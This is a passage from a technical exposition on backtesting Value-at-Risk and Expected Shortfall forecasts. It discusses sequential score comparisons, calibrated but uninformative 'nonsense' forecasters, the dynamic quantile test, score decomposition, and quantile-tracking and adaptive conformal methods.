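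They also let the assessor restrict the hypothesis to days that meet a condition known when the forecasts were made. A supervisor could test days with high forecast volatility separately, and might find that A is better on calm days and B in crises. Nolde and Ziegel considered a related approach for comparative backtests but rejected it because conflicting results would not give them a definite answer about which procedure to prefer. For a risk manager, however, the split result seems more useful than either total in the table.

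### Sequential estimates of the average difference

Choe and Ramdas instead estimate the average lead over the whole record so far. With scores as penalties, the quantity they estimate after $t$ days is

$$\Delta_t=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}\big[S(x_i,Y_i)-S(x_i',Y_i)\mid\mathcal{G}_{i-1}\big],$$

where $x_i$ and $x_i'$ are the two forecasts. A positive value means that the second forecaster did better on average. No long-run mean appears in the formula, so none has to exist.

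They describe the data as a game in which two forecasters issue their figures and a third player, Reality, then chooses the distribution of the outcome. Reality may respond to the forecasts and may even make one outcome certain. In that case, each expected difference in scores equals the observed one, so $\Delta_t$ is the average observed difference. The method therefore doesn't require the losses to be random, much as Davis doesn't assume that his data came from any of his candidate processes.

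The result is a confidence sequence, which gives one interval for each day. With probability at least 95%, every interval contains that day's $\Delta_t$. The simplest version requires each score difference to be sub-Gaussian given the past, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution of known scale. Any difference with known, fixed bounds satisfies this. The interval after $t$ days is the observed average plus or minus $u(t)/t$, where $u$ is a boundary that the accumulated random error probably never crosses.

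For VaR, each day's difference in pinball scores has fixed bounds once it is divided by the gap between the two forecasts. At the 95% level, the lower forecast's score minus the higher forecast's score, divided by the gap, lies between −0.05 and 0.95 whatever the loss. The gap is known before the loss, so dividing by it doesn't change which forecast has the lower expected score on a given day, but it does change how much each day counts.

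Suppose one forecaster's VaR is always lower than the other's. With a standard boundary tuned for 250 days, the simple interval extends about 0.096 on either side of the average. The lower forecast can never lead by more than 0.05, so one year of data cannot show that it is better, even if there are no exceedances. With no exceedances and a boundary tuned for the longer record, about 920 days would be enough. A conventional 95% interval for independent days with a 5% exceedance rate extends only about 0.027 on either side after 250 days. The main method of Choe and Ramdas adapts the interval to the observed variability of the differences, which should narrow it considerably here because most of the differences equal −0.05.

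Their baseball example also shows how slow such comparisons can be. They compare the win probabilities from the website FiveThirtyEight with those implied by Las Vegas betting odds for 25,165 Major League games from 2010 to 2019. The Vegas forecasts were better on average, but the intervals showed this clearly only from about the 10,000th game. At one forecast per trading day, 10,000 forecasts would take 40 years, although a larger difference in quality would show up sooner.

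ES is harder because its score differences have no fixed bounds. With the logarithmic joint score, a very large loss can make the lower of two ES forecasts look worse by any amount, but the lower forecast can look better only by up to a limit known the evening before. A gambler can therefore bet safely only that the lower forecast is worse, the same asymmetry as in e-backtesting. Choe and Ramdas offer an approximate confidence sequence for unbounded scores, but its guarantee holds only in large samples.

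All these guarantees concern past performance. In the earlier example, A's average lead on raw scores is 0.01 after the 900 calm days, and an interval around that figure is correct. After 45 crisis days the lead is gone, and an interval around zero is also correct, but the first interval did not indicate that this would happen. To infer from a past lead that A will do better next year, a supervisor has to assume that next year will resemble the record, for example by assuming stationarity. Choe and Ramdas don't need this assumption because they don't make a prediction.

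### Calibration under the same scrutiny

Davis's theorems and the long-run result for VaR scores both describe limiting behavior, and neither requires stationarity or mixing. Those conditions matter only when computing a p-value from a finite record.

For VaR, calibration has a clear advantage here because the coin-toss result gives the exact distribution of the exceedance count. No such result exists for score comparisons, because the hypothesis that two forecasters are equally good does not determine the distribution of their score differences.

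This advantage shrinks when the assessor wants to know more than the exceedance rate. Nolde and Ziegel's test of conditional calibration is valid only in large samples and under conditions from Giacomini and White. It is still simpler than a score comparison in one respect, because if the forecasts are correct given all past information, the daily terms in the test statistic are uncorrelated and the assessor can estimate their variance without allowing for correlation over time. A test that the errors are zero only on average doesn't have this simplification and needs mixing assumptions. Nolde and Ziegel note that the theory for such a test on several risk measures at once, such as VaR and ES, had not yet been developed.

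For ES, Davis's theorem and conventional score comparisons both require finite variances. E-backtesting avoids this requirement, but only by testing in one direction. The necessary assumptions therefore depend more on whether the forecast is of VaR or ES than on whether it is judged by calibration or scores.

In the table, "fixed length" means that the assessor must choose the number of days in advance.

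| Method | Question answered | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis's criterion for VaR | Do the errors average out as they would for correct forecasts? | Continuous conditional distributions | In the limit only |
| Davis's criterion for means | The same, for forecasts of a mean | Finite variances that add up to infinity; realised variation keeps pace with predicted variation | In the limit only |
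| Binomial exceedance test | Is the exceedance rate right? | Continuous conditional distributions; one-day forecasts | Exact, fixed length |
| Conditional calibration test | Are the forecasts right, given chosen past information? | Giacomini and White's conditions | Approximate, fixed length |
| E-backtesting of ES | Is ES too low, or VaR wrong, on any day? | Finite means | False alarm limit at all times |
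| Diebold–Mariano test | Which forecaster has the lower long-run expected score? | Stationary score differences with finite variance and limited dependence | Approximate, fixed length |
| Score comparison under Giacomini and White's conditions | Which forecaster has the lower average expected score? | Mixing; fixed estimation window; limits on tails | Approximate, fixed length |
| Henzi and Ziegel | Is one forecaster at least as good every day? | Yes-or-no events | False alarm limit at all times |
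| Choe and Ramdas | Who has done better on average so far? | Score differences that are bounded or have light tails | Intervals valid at all times |

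## Calibrated forecasts that carry no information

A VaR forecaster can produce independent exceedances at the right rate without looking at any data. In the simplest method, given by Holzmann and Eulert, the forecaster of a 99% VaR reports an extremely high figure 99 times, then an extremely low one, and repeats the cycle. The loss exceeds only the low figure, so the exceedance rate is 1%. Davis calls this a "nonsense" predictor and adapts it to 95% VaR by using the low figure on 5 days out of every 100.

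### How nonsense passes the tests

Suppose losses are independent and standard normal, so that the correct 95% VaR is 1.645 every day. The nonsense forecaster reports +4 for nineteen days and −4 on the twentieth. A loss exceeds 4 on about three days in 100,000 and falls below −4 equally rarely, so she almost always has 12 or 13 exceedances in 250 days. A perfect forecaster has 12.5 on average, but her count typically misses that figure by three or four, so she usually does worse than the nonsense forecaster when judged by how close the exceedance rate is to 5%. Holzmann and Eulert point out that the share of exceedances for correct forecasts approaches its target only at the usual statistical rate, and that a forecaster needs a contrived pattern like this one to do better.

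An exceedance every twentieth day would look suspicious. Engle and Manganelli (1999), in *CAViaR*, remove the pattern by choosing between the high and low figures at random. Each day, independently of everything else, the forecaster reports −4 with probability 5% and +4 otherwise. Her exceedances are then independent and have probability 5.003%. No test that uses only the record of exceedances can distinguish her from a perfect forecaster with any realistic amount of data.

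A bank could hardly report a VaR of −4, because that would mean it expected to gain at least 4 with 95% probability. But the trick also works without negative figures. If the forecaster reports 0 on a randomly chosen tenth of days and +4 on the rest, losses exceed the forecast on half of the days when it is 0, and still on 5% of days overall.

### What exposes it

Her strategy is visible in the forecasts themselves. The table sorts the days by forecast and uses the VaR identification function $V(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}-0.95$. The last column gives the average score in Davis's form, $x+(y-x)^+/0.05$, which equals the loss plus the pinball score divided by 0.05.

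| Forecast | Share of days | Exceedance rate | Mean of $V$ | Mean of forecast × $V$ | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 95% | 0.003% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| −4 | 5% | 99.997% | −0.95 | 3.80 | 76.0 |
| Both together | 100% | 5.003% | 0.00 | 0.38 | 7.6 |
| 1.645 every day | 100% | 5% | 0 | 0 | 2.06 |

Within each group, the exceedance rate is far from 5%. This test sorts the days by VaR forecast, just as a test of a weather forecaster sorts them by forecast probability of rain.

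Multiplying each day's $V$ by the forecast has a similar effect. The mean of $V$ is zero because small positive errors on most days cancel large negative errors on a few. The forecast is negative on exactly those few days, so the product is positive every day and the errors no longer cancel.

The score shows that her forecasts are poor because it adds a penalty of £20 for every pound by which the loss exceeds the forecast. On days when she forecasts −4, the excess averages 4. A forecaster who reported +4 every day would score 4.0. The −4 days give the nonsense forecaster the right exceedance rate, but they raise her score to nearly twice that.

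### Four requirements

A VaR forecaster can be right in several senses:

- **On average.** The overall exceedance rate is 5%.
- **Given the forecast.** Among the days with any particular forecast, the exceedance rate is 5%.
- **Given past exceedances.** The probability of an exceedance is 5% whatever the earlier pattern of exceedances.
- **Given all information.** The probability is 5% given everything known the evening before.

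Nolde and Ziegel call their weakest form of calibration "calibration on average" and their strongest "conditional calibration". Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, study calibration given the forecast. A user can take each figure at face value if the forecasts are calibrated in this sense.

Being right given all information implies the other three, and each of the others implies being right on average. Neither of the two in the middle implies the other. The random nonsense forecast is right given past exceedances but wrong given the forecast, and a constant forecast can be the reverse.

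Only the strongest requirement, that an exceedance has probability 5% and is independent of all available information, determines the forecast. Holzmann and Eulert state this for conditional distributions that are continuous and strictly increasing. Under this requirement, the conditional probability of an exceedance is 5% every day, so the forecast must be the 95% quantile of that day's conditional distribution, the only figure with that exceedance probability.

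"All information" means all the information a particular forecaster has, so two forecasters with different data can both meet the requirement. Both will have independent exceedances as long as their data include the past losses. Independent exceedances therefore do not show that a forecaster used all the information she could have used.

### Tests that use only exceedances

Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, observed that most of the literature tested only whether outcomes fell within the stated limits at the right overall rate. That test is inadequate when volatility changes, because a forecaster can pass it while being too cautious in calm periods and too optimistic in rough ones.

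His tests let the probability of an exceedance depend on whether one occurred the day before. This probability is $\pi_{01}$ after a day without an exceedance and $\pi_{11}$ after a day with one. *Backtesting Value‐at‐Risk* sets out the three hypotheses that this framework separates: that the overall rate is right, that exceedances are independent ($\pi_{01}=\pi_{11}$), and that both hold ($\pi_{01}=\pi_{11}=5\%$ for a 95% VaR). A likelihood ratio test of each hypothesis compares how well the model fits the data with and without that restriction.

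Davis's test for clustering uses the same kind of model, a two-state Markov chain, with the overall rate fixed at its correct value. If $\theta$ is the probability that a day without an exceedance follows a day with one, then for 95% VaR

$$\pi_{11}=1-\theta,\qquad \pi_{01}=\frac{0.05}{0.95}\,\theta.$$

If $\theta$ is 0.8, for example, the chance of an exceedance is 20% on the day after an exceedance and 4.2% on other days. Davis estimates $\theta$ by maximum likelihood from the numbers of pairs of successive days in which both, one or neither had an exceedance, and finds the rejection limits by simulation.

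The two approaches usually agree. Suppose a bank has twelve exceedances in 250 days. If three of them come the day after another exceedance, both tests reject independence at the 5% level. If only two do, neither test rejects.

At this sample size, Davis's test cannot detect exceedances that are too evenly spaced. A perfect 95% forecaster has exceedances on successive days only about 0.6 times a year on average, so a year with none is not unusual. The test therefore passes even the fixed pattern of nineteen high forecasts and one low one, and it still does with 1,000 days of data. For 90% VaR, exceedances are common enough that 1,000 days give both a lower limit (0.84) and an upper limit (0.95) around the correct value of 0.90.

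Both tests use only the record of which days had exceedances, so the random nonsense forecaster passes them as often as a perfect forecaster does. Checking for dependence on exceedances more than one day earlier would not help, because hers are independent of all earlier ones.

### The dynamic quantile test

Engle and Manganelli designed their test with this example in mind. For each day they define a "hit" variable, which for a 95% VaR is 0.95 if an exceedance occurs and −0.05 if not. This is $V$ with the opposite sign. If the forecasts are right given everything known the evening before, none of that information helps to predict the hit variable.

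They therefore regress the hits on a constant, several earlier hits and the VaR forecast itself. An assessor can add other variables, such as a volatility estimate. Adding an indicator for each calendar year tests whether the exceedance rate was right in every year. If the forecasts are right, all the coefficients should be zero apart from sampling error. The test statistic is the sum of the squared fitted values divided by the variance of the hits when the forecasts are correct, 0.05 × 0.95. In large samples it follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per coefficient.

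A constant and the forecast together predict the nonsense forecaster's hits perfectly. After 250 days the statistic is about 250, far above the 5% critical value of 5.99 for two coefficients.

The test also detects milder faults of the same kind. Engle and Manganelli describe nonsense as an extreme case of measurement error. Suppose the correct figure is 1.645, and a forecaster adds 0.5 to it on a random half of days and subtracts 0.5 on the rest. Losses exceed the higher figure 1.6% of the time and the lower one 12.6% of the time. Any random noise in a VaR forecast makes low figures too low and high figures too high, and a regression on the forecast can detect this.

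When an assessor applies the test to the data used to fit the model, the hits depend on estimated parameters, which changes the distribution of the test statistic.

### Choosing test functions

The dynamic quantile test closely resembles Nolde and Ziegel's test of conditional calibration, which checks whether the errors, multiplied by quantities known the evening before, average zero. They call these quantities test functions. With a single test function $h_t$, their statistic is

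$$T_1=n\,\frac{\big(\tfrac1n\sum_t h_tV_t\big)^2}{\tfrac1n\sum_t (h_tV_t)^2}.$$

Setting $h_t=1$ gives a test of the exceedance rate. Setting $h_t$ equal to the forecast gives a statistic of about 47 for the nonsense forecaster after 250 days, compared with a 5% critical value of 3.84. With several test functions, a matrix replaces the denominator. For VaR and ES together, Nolde and Ziegel use a function that divides by estimated volatility, so their test is closely related to McNeil and Frey's test of exceedance residuals.

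Including past errors in $h_t$ would let a test detect clustering, but when Nolde and Ziegel did this in a two-sided test of 99% VaR, the test rejected every method in their simulation, even the forecaster who knew the true process. They suspect that the statistic converges too slowly to its theoretical distribution, and a referee suggested that an unstable variance estimate could be the cause.

A small calculation supports both explanations. Let $h_t$ be the previous day's error. A perfect 99% forecaster has exceedances on two successive days once in 10,000 days on average, but these pairs account for almost all the variance of $h_tV_t$. The simulation runs for 5,000 days, so there is about a 61% chance that it contains no such pair. In that case the estimated variance is about fifty times too small and $T_1$ is roughly 25, so a perfect forecaster would fail more often than not.

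The choice of test functions also affects results on real data. For the 99% VaR of the Nasdaq index, all six of Nolde and Ziegel's methods fail when the test functions are a constant and the forecast. When the previous day's error replaces the forecast, three of the six pass, with p-values between 0.11 and 0.29. Nolde and Ziegel say the first test may be too strict for practical use, but that the failures may also reflect a fault in the volatility model that all six methods share.

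In a one-sided test, where the supervisor objects only to low forecasts, the test functions must never be negative, because a negative one would make caution look like a fault. Nolde and Ziegel use a constant and the absolute value of the forecast. This pair misses the nonsense forecaster who reports +4 and −4, since the absolute value is 4 every day. It also misses the one who reports 0 and +4, because the absolute value gives no weight to the days when she reports 0 and her VaR is too low. An indicator for unusually low forecasts would detect both.

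### Why no list of test functions is complete

A forecast is right given all information if and only if $h_tV_t$ has mean zero for every test function $h_t$. An assessor can try only finitely many test functions, and for any finite list, some wrong forecasts will pass.

Suppose that days come in three equally common kinds, with volatility 1, 2 and 3, and that an assessor uses two test functions, a constant and the volatility. A forecaster has an exceedance rate of 3% on days with volatility 1, 9% on days with volatility 2 and 3% on days with volatility 3. Her average rate is 5%. Her mean errors on the three kinds of day are 0.02, −0.04 and 0.02, and weighting them by volatility gives

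$$1(0.02)+2(-0.04)+3(0.02)=0.$$

She passes both checks although her forecasts are wrong every day. The same thing can happen with any number of test functions. With $q$ functions, the mean errors must satisfy $q$ linear equations, which have nonzero solutions if the available information distinguishes more than $q$ kinds of day.

An indicator for days with volatility 2 would catch this forecaster, but she could then hide an error in a finer distinction. Adding many functions does not solve this, because each one needs enough data for a reliable estimate. Nolde and Ziegel recommend choosing functions that represent the most important information available the evening before, and say that more research is needed on how to do so. The supervisor also has reason not to announce the whole list, because a bank could use it to look for errors that the functions do not detect.

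### A constant forecast

Nonsense is easy to recognise once someone looks at the forecasts. A constant forecast looks respectable and can be almost as uninformative.

Suppose losses are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 on calm days, which are 80% of the total, and 3 on rough days. The correct 95% VaR is 1.64 on calm days and 4.93 on rough ones. A forecaster who always reports 2.37 has a long-run exceedance rate of 5%. Since her forecast never changes, she is also calibrated given her forecast. Yet losses exceed it on 0.9% of calm days and 21% of rough ones. Her average score is 3.89, compared with 2.89 for someone who reports the correct VaR every day.

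The timing of the rough days determines whether a test of past exceedances catches her. If they come in long spells, about 19% of her exceedances are followed by another the next day. Davis's test would usually detect this with 1,000 days of data, where the limit is 12%, but not with 250 days, where the limit is 24%.

If the rough days are instead scattered at random but known in advance, for example because a company has announced when it will publish its results, her exceedances are independent. She is right on average, right given the forecast and right given past exceedances. A calibration test detects her error only if the assessor uses the announcements as a test function. In a typical year of 250 days, 50 are rough, and she has about eleven exceedances on them instead of two or three.

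An assessor who compares scores does not have to make such a guess, because only the rival forecaster needs to know about the announcements. This is the practical value of Holzmann and Eulert's theorem that more information improves the expected score of a forecaster who uses it correctly.

### Splitting the score

Gneiting and Resin show how one average score can reflect both calibration and information. They compare three forecasts: the original, a recalibrated version, and the best constant. To recalibrate, take all the days with the same forecast and replace that forecast by the correct quantile of the losses on those days. The average score then splits into

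$$\text{score}=\text{miscalibration}-\text{discrimination}+\text{uncertainty}.$$

Miscalibration is how much recalibrating the forecast improves its score. Discrimination is how much the recalibrated forecast beats the best constant forecast. Uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast, which is the same for every forecaster.

One of their examples makes the terms concrete. It has the same setting as Fissler and colleagues' simulation, in which each day's loss has its own normally distributed mean $\mu$ that only some forecasters know. With 95% VaR and Davis's form of the score, the components are:

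| Forecast | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu+1.645$, the correct VaR given $\mu$ | 0 | 0.854 | 2.917 | 2.063 |
| $\mu+2.145$, too high by 0.5 | 0.196 | 0.854 | 2.917 | 2.259 |
| 2.326 every day | 0 | 0 | 2.917 | 2.917 |
| +6 or −6 at random | 8.483 | 0 | 2.917 | 11.400 |

Neither the constant nor the nonsense forecast helps a risk manager tell a dangerous day from a safe one, so both have zero discrimination. They differ only in miscalibration. A test of calibration given the forecast therefore rejects the nonsense forecast but can never reject the correct constant.

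The forecaster who is always 0.5 too high has an exceedance rate of 1.6%, or about four exceedances a year instead of twelve or thirteen. A two-sided frequency test would usually reject her forecasts and pass the constant forecaster's, even though hers score better. Subtracting 0.5 would make her forecasts perfect, but no adjustment can add the information that the constant forecast lacks.

With real data, most forecast values occur only once, so grouping identical forecasts is impossible. Gneiting and Resin instead pool neighbouring values, requiring only that the recalibrated forecast never fall as the original forecast rises. They illustrate the method with two models that forecast mean butterfly numbers, scored by squared error. Miscalibration is 0.031 for the simpler model and 0.033 for the other, while discrimination is 0.461 and 0.502. The second model scores better because it distinguishes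 better between large and small populations. The small miscalibration terms are not a concern, since recalibrating to a finite sample nearly always improves the score a little.

Discrimination has no natural threshold for an acceptable score. A low score can mean that the forecaster ignored useful data or that no useful data was available, and the only way to tell which is to find a forecaster who does better.

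### Davis's comparison on the FTSE 100

Davis compared his own feedback algorithm's forecasts of weekly FTSE 100 returns with those of a nonsense predictor of this kind. The predictor reports either +6% or −6%, which are close to the limits of the returns in the series. The algorithm had a much lower average score in all 1,000 of his 500-week windows.

The nonsense predictor is easy to beat, however. At the 90% level, each percentage point by which the return exceeds the forecast adds 10 points to the score. If returns average about zero and nearly always stay between the two figures, the predictor scores about 6 in the 90% of weeks when it gives the high figure and 54 in the others, or 10.8 on average. A constant forecast of +6% would score only a little over 6. The comparison shows that scores can expose nonsense, but not that the algorithm tracks changing risk well. A constant forecast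 equal to the long-run 90% quantile would have been a harder test of that.

### Measuring sensitivity to the data

Davis also suggests a way to recognise nonsense without using outcomes. Of two forecasters who both pass the calibration tests, he would prefer the one whose forecasts respond more to the data. Let $A(X)$ be the forecast based on past data $X=(X_1,\dots,X_n)$. Change the data slightly in a direction $Z$ and measure how fast the forecast changes:

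$$\partial_Z A=\lim_{\varepsilon\downarrow0}\frac{A(X+\varepsilon Z)-A(X)}{\varepsilon}.$$

If $Z=(1,\dots,1)$, every past observation rises by the same small amount. The nonsense predictor then has a sensitivity of practically zero, and Davis's own algorithm has one of nearly 1. Davis also suggests weights that decline with age, to emphasise recent data. He leaves further study of sensitivity to future research.

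As it stands, the measure does not separate good forecasts from bad ones. Consider a forecaster who estimates volatility by the standard deviation of recent losses and reports 1.645 times that figure. Raising every past loss by the same amount leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so her forecast has a sensitivity of zero, the same as a nonsense forecast, even though it may track risk well. A forecast that uses the quantile of all losses since records began has a sensitivity of 1, even though it hardly reacts to a crisis.

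A nonsense forecaster can also fake sensitivity. If losses are independent and standard normal, she could forecast twice yesterday's loss plus 12 with probability 95%, or minus 12 with probability 5%. Her exceedances would still be practically independent and occur at a rate of 5%, but her sensitivity would be 2, higher than that of Davis's algorithm.

The measure also requires knowing what the forecaster would have reported if the data had been different. The weak prequential principle excludes this kind of evidence, and a supervisor could obtain it only by running the bank's model. Davis accepts this, writing that diagnostics beyond calibration "are functions of the predictors only". His score comparison is a counterexample, since it needs only the forecasts and the returns that followed.

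## Forecasting rules that are calibrated on any data

The algorithm that Davis compared with the nonsense predictor uses its past exceedances to correct its forecasts. A stronger version of this correction reaches the right exceedance rate on any series of losses that stays within fixed limits, even if the forecaster knows nothing about how the losses arise.

### Davis's algorithm

Every week, Davis takes the last 20 weekly returns on the FTSE 100 and uses the second largest as his forecast of the 90% quantile of the next return. He works with the upper tail of returns, so the forecast is the 90% VaR of a trader who has bet on the index falling.

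Returns exceeded these forecasts about 9% of the time instead of 10%. Davis suggests this may be because he chose the highest possible 90% quantile of the 20 values. Any figure from the third-largest to the second-largest return qualifies, and he used the second largest. Counting ranks supports his explanation. If returns were independent draws from one continuous distribution, the next return would be equally likely to take any of the 21 ranks among itself and the previous 20, so it would exceed the second largest of the 20 with probability 2/21, or about 9.5%.

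To remove the error, Davis adds a correction. If $\hat q_{k+1}$ is the uncorrected forecast and $y_k$ is the exceedance rate of the corrected forecasts over the first $k$ weeks, the new forecast is

$$q_{k+1}=\hat q_{k+1}+1.2\,(y_k-0.1).$$

When the rate so far is 11%, the forecast rises by 1.2 percentage points, which is large relative to the median forecast of about 2.8%. From week 500 to week 1,500, the cumulative exceedance rate stayed between 9.67% and 10.33%. The table shows how far, in percentage points, it deviated from 10% between each starting week and week 1,500.

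| From week | Standard deviation for independent exceedances | Furthest below 10% | Furthest above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.24 | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 0.91 | 1.22 |
| 250 | 1.90 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 1.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Davis's preprint lists the last standard deviation as 1.84%, but his formula, $\sqrt{0.1\times0.9/500}$, gives 1.34%. He gives the data period as both 1984–2013 and 1994–2013, and one of his slides has 1984–2012. The table's data must start in 1984, since 1,500 weeks are almost 29 years.

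Davis observes that the deviations are well within sampling error and that calibration held through the crisis of 2007–09. But the rate is closer to 10% than correct forecasts would usually bring it, so the close match is partly a product of the feedback. A perfect forecaster with independent exceedances has only about an 18% chance of being within 0.33 percentage points of the target at week 500, and a smaller chance of also staying that close for the next 1,000 weeks.

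The exceedances also pass Davis's dependence test. He estimates that the probability of no exceedance in the week after an exceedance is 0.8980, compared with 0.9 under independence. For 95% forecasts, which use the largest of the last 20 returns and the same kind of correction, the estimate is 0.9481. In moving windows of 500 weeks, the 90% forecasts fail only occasionally at the 5% level. The correction does not guarantee that exceedances are independent, so these results are more informative about the algorithm than its exceedance rate is.

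The correction does not guarantee a rate of exactly 10%. For example, if returns are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 2%, the uncorrected forecasts are slightly too high. They need lowering permanently, but the correction lowers them only while the achieved rate is below 10%, so the rate settles at about 9.95%. The algorithm therefore strictly fails Davis's own criterion on this series, although detecting the shortfall would take thousands of years of weekly data.

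Other series keep the rate further from its target. Suppose returns climb from −10% to +10% in ten weekly steps of two percentage points, drop back to −10% for twenty weeks, and then repeat the cycle. During most of the climb, each return is four points above the second largest of the previous 20. The correction stops these exceedances only when it reaches four points, which requires an exceedance rate of 13.3%. The rate therefore stays near 13.3% forever.

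### A rule with a guarantee

Davis's correction depends on the average error, so each additional exceedance has less effect as the record grows. The problem disappears if every exceedance has the same effect. Suppose a forecaster of 95% VaR chooses a step size $\eta$. After an exceedance she raises her forecast by 95% of $\eta$, and after any other day she lowers it by 5% of $\eta$:

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta\,(e_t-0.05),$$

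where $e_t$ is 1 if day $t$ has an exceedance and 0 otherwise. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, call this rule quantile tracking. They derive it from the pinball score, since each change moves the forecast in the direction that would have lowered the latest penalty.

When we add up this equation over $T$ days, all the forecasts in between cancel. If $N$ is the number of exceedances,

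$$q_{T+1}-q_1=\eta\,(N-0.05\,T).$$

The number of excess exceedances is therefore the total movement of the forecast divided by the step size. If every loss lies between $-b$ and $b$, the forecast cannot move far. Once it is above $b$, no exceedance is possible and it must fall. Once it is below $-b$, an exceedance is certain and it must rise. A forecaster who starts at 0 therefore stays between $-b-\eta$ and $b+\eta$, which gives

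$$\left|\frac{N}{T}-0.05\right|\le\frac{b+\eta}{\eta\,T}.$$

The bound holds for every series of losses within the limits, including one chosen by an opponent who sees each forecast first. The argument does not use probability, and the forecaster does not need to know $b$.

For example, suppose losses lie between −£10 million and £10 million and the step is £1 million. The number of exceedances never differs from its target by more than 11, so the exceedance rate is off by at most 4.4 percentage points after 250 days, 1.1 points after 1,000 and 0.11 points after 10,000. For a perfect forecaster, the standard deviation of the count is 3.4 after 250 days and 21.8 after 10,000, and it keeps growing. In the long run, the tracker matches the target more closely than correct forecasts would. It passes Davis's criterion with every norming sequence that Theorem 5.2 allows, and with any that grows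 more slowly but still without limit.

A larger step tightens the guarantee but makes the forecasts worse. With a step of £10 million, the count stays within 2 of its target. A bank using this step for 99% VaR would raise its forecast by £9.9 million after an exceedance and lower it by £0.1 million after any other day. It would have at most four exceedances in its first 250 days, whatever its losses, which is few enough for the green zone of the Basel count. With a step of £1 billion, the 95% forecast jumps by £950 million after an exceedance, then falls by £50 million a day until another exceedance is certain. This is nearly the same as the nonsense forecast, with about nineteen absurdly high figures for each absurdly low one.

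Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, explain why such a rule can be calibrated and still forecast badly. A tracker makes the derivatives of the daily scores average out to zero, but the average score can still be high because the forecasts can keep jumping from one side of the best figure to the other. A low average score also does not guarantee that the derivatives average out to zero.

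They illustrate this with forecasts of a mean. The outcomes are independent and standard normal, and each day the forecaster moves 20% of the way from her current forecast to the latest outcome. Her average error tends to zero, but in the long run her average squared error is about 11% higher than if she always reported the true mean.

The same cancellation works for Expected Shortfall, because ES is the mean of the ridge quantity $R_t$ when VaR is right. A forecaster can move her ES forecast $r_t$ a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards each new $R_t$. The average of $R_t-r_t$ over $T$ days is then $(r_{T+1}-r_1)/(\eta T)$. If losses are bounded, her average result in the ridge backtest therefore tends to zero on any data.

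The guarantee is much weaker than for VaR, however. Suppose the 95% VaR forecast is always £1 million and no loss exceeds £10 million. $R_t$ can be anything from £1 million to £181 million, because the excess over VaR is multiplied by twenty. With $\eta=0.01$, the bound on the average error after 250 days is £72 million. With $\eta=1$ the bound is £0.72 million, but then each ES forecast is the previous day's $R_t$, which is £1 million after a quiet day and can be well over £100 million after a bad one. The average error can be arbitrarily large if losses have no upper limit.

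### Adaptive conformal inference

In practice, a forecaster would start from a good model and use feedback only to correct it. Conformal prediction does this by widening or narrowing a model's forecasts according to its errors on earlier data. Its usual guarantee applies to each forecast, but requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the observations is equally likely. Financial losses are not exchangeable, because their volatility comes in spells.

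Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, remove the requirement by adjusting the level at which they consult the model. For a 95% VaR, the forecaster starts with the model's 95% quantile. On day $t$ she reports its $1-\alpha_t$ quantile, where

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(0.05-e_t).$$

After an exceedance she moves further into the tail, and after other days she moves back slightly. If the level $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, she reports an infinite VaR, which no loss can exceed. The level therefore stays within $\gamma$ of the range from 0 to 1, and by the same cancellation the exceedance rate tends to 5% on every series, including unbounded ones.

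Gibbs and Candès use $\gamma=0.005$ in their experiments, which guarantees that the error in the exceedance rate is at most about $191/T$ after $T$ days. This limit is 19 percentage points after 1,000 days and falls to one point only after 76 years of trading. The guarantee is almost useless over any period that matters to a bank, so the method has to be justified by how it performs in practice.

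The corrected method did well in a test on stock prices. The test used a volatility model fitted to the last 1,250 days to forecast 90% ranges for squared daily returns, and measured coverage over 500-day windows. Of the twelve stocks examined, the paper shows four on which the uncorrected method clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis. The corrected ranges contained the outcome about as often as they would have if each had an independent 90% chance of doing so.

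*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this kind of guarantee weaker than the usual one because it concerns only the average over the whole data stream. A forecaster can meet it by being too cautious for a year and then too optimistic for a month or two.

Later work tries to make the corrections faster and steadier. In their 2023 paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues extend tracking to unbounded data by using corrections that become infinite when the accumulated excess is large. Their theorem covers any correction that reaches full strength once the excess passes a threshold that grows more slowly than the length of the record. It doesn't cover Davis's correction, which equals 1.2 times the excess divided by the number of weeks and so weakens too quickly.

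They also add a model that predicts the next error. Over one ten-week period, an official forecast's 80% ranges for COVID-19 deaths in California contained the outcome only twice, while the corrected ranges contained it seven times. They attribute the improvement to what the added model learned from errors in other states. The guarantee would have held without this extra information.

Choosing the step size is still a problem. After a sudden change in the data, strong corrections restore coverage quickly but can make it oscillate, while weak ones can leave it too low for a long time. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) describes this trade-off and therefore combines several correction rules.

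Researchers have begun to apply these methods to VaR. *Proxy-Reliance Control in Conformal Recalibration of One-Sided Value-at-Risk* (2026) describes how Dean Fantazzini used adaptive conformal inference in 2024 to compute VaR for many crypto-assets. It also cites more recent work that gives more weight to past periods resembling the present. *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets* (2026) calibrates the VaR of portfolios whose loss distribution changes, and *Reliable Real-Time Value at Risk Estimation via Quantile Regression Forest* (2026) combines conformal calibration with a machine-learning estimate of the quantile. If a bank uses such a method, a supervisor learns little from a good long-run exceedance rate, because the correction would produce one with almost any underlying model.

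### Forecasters who know the test

Statisticians and economists have written many papers on whether a better test could avoid this. Most are about probability forecasts, such as the chance of rain, and the calibration table that groups days by forecast.

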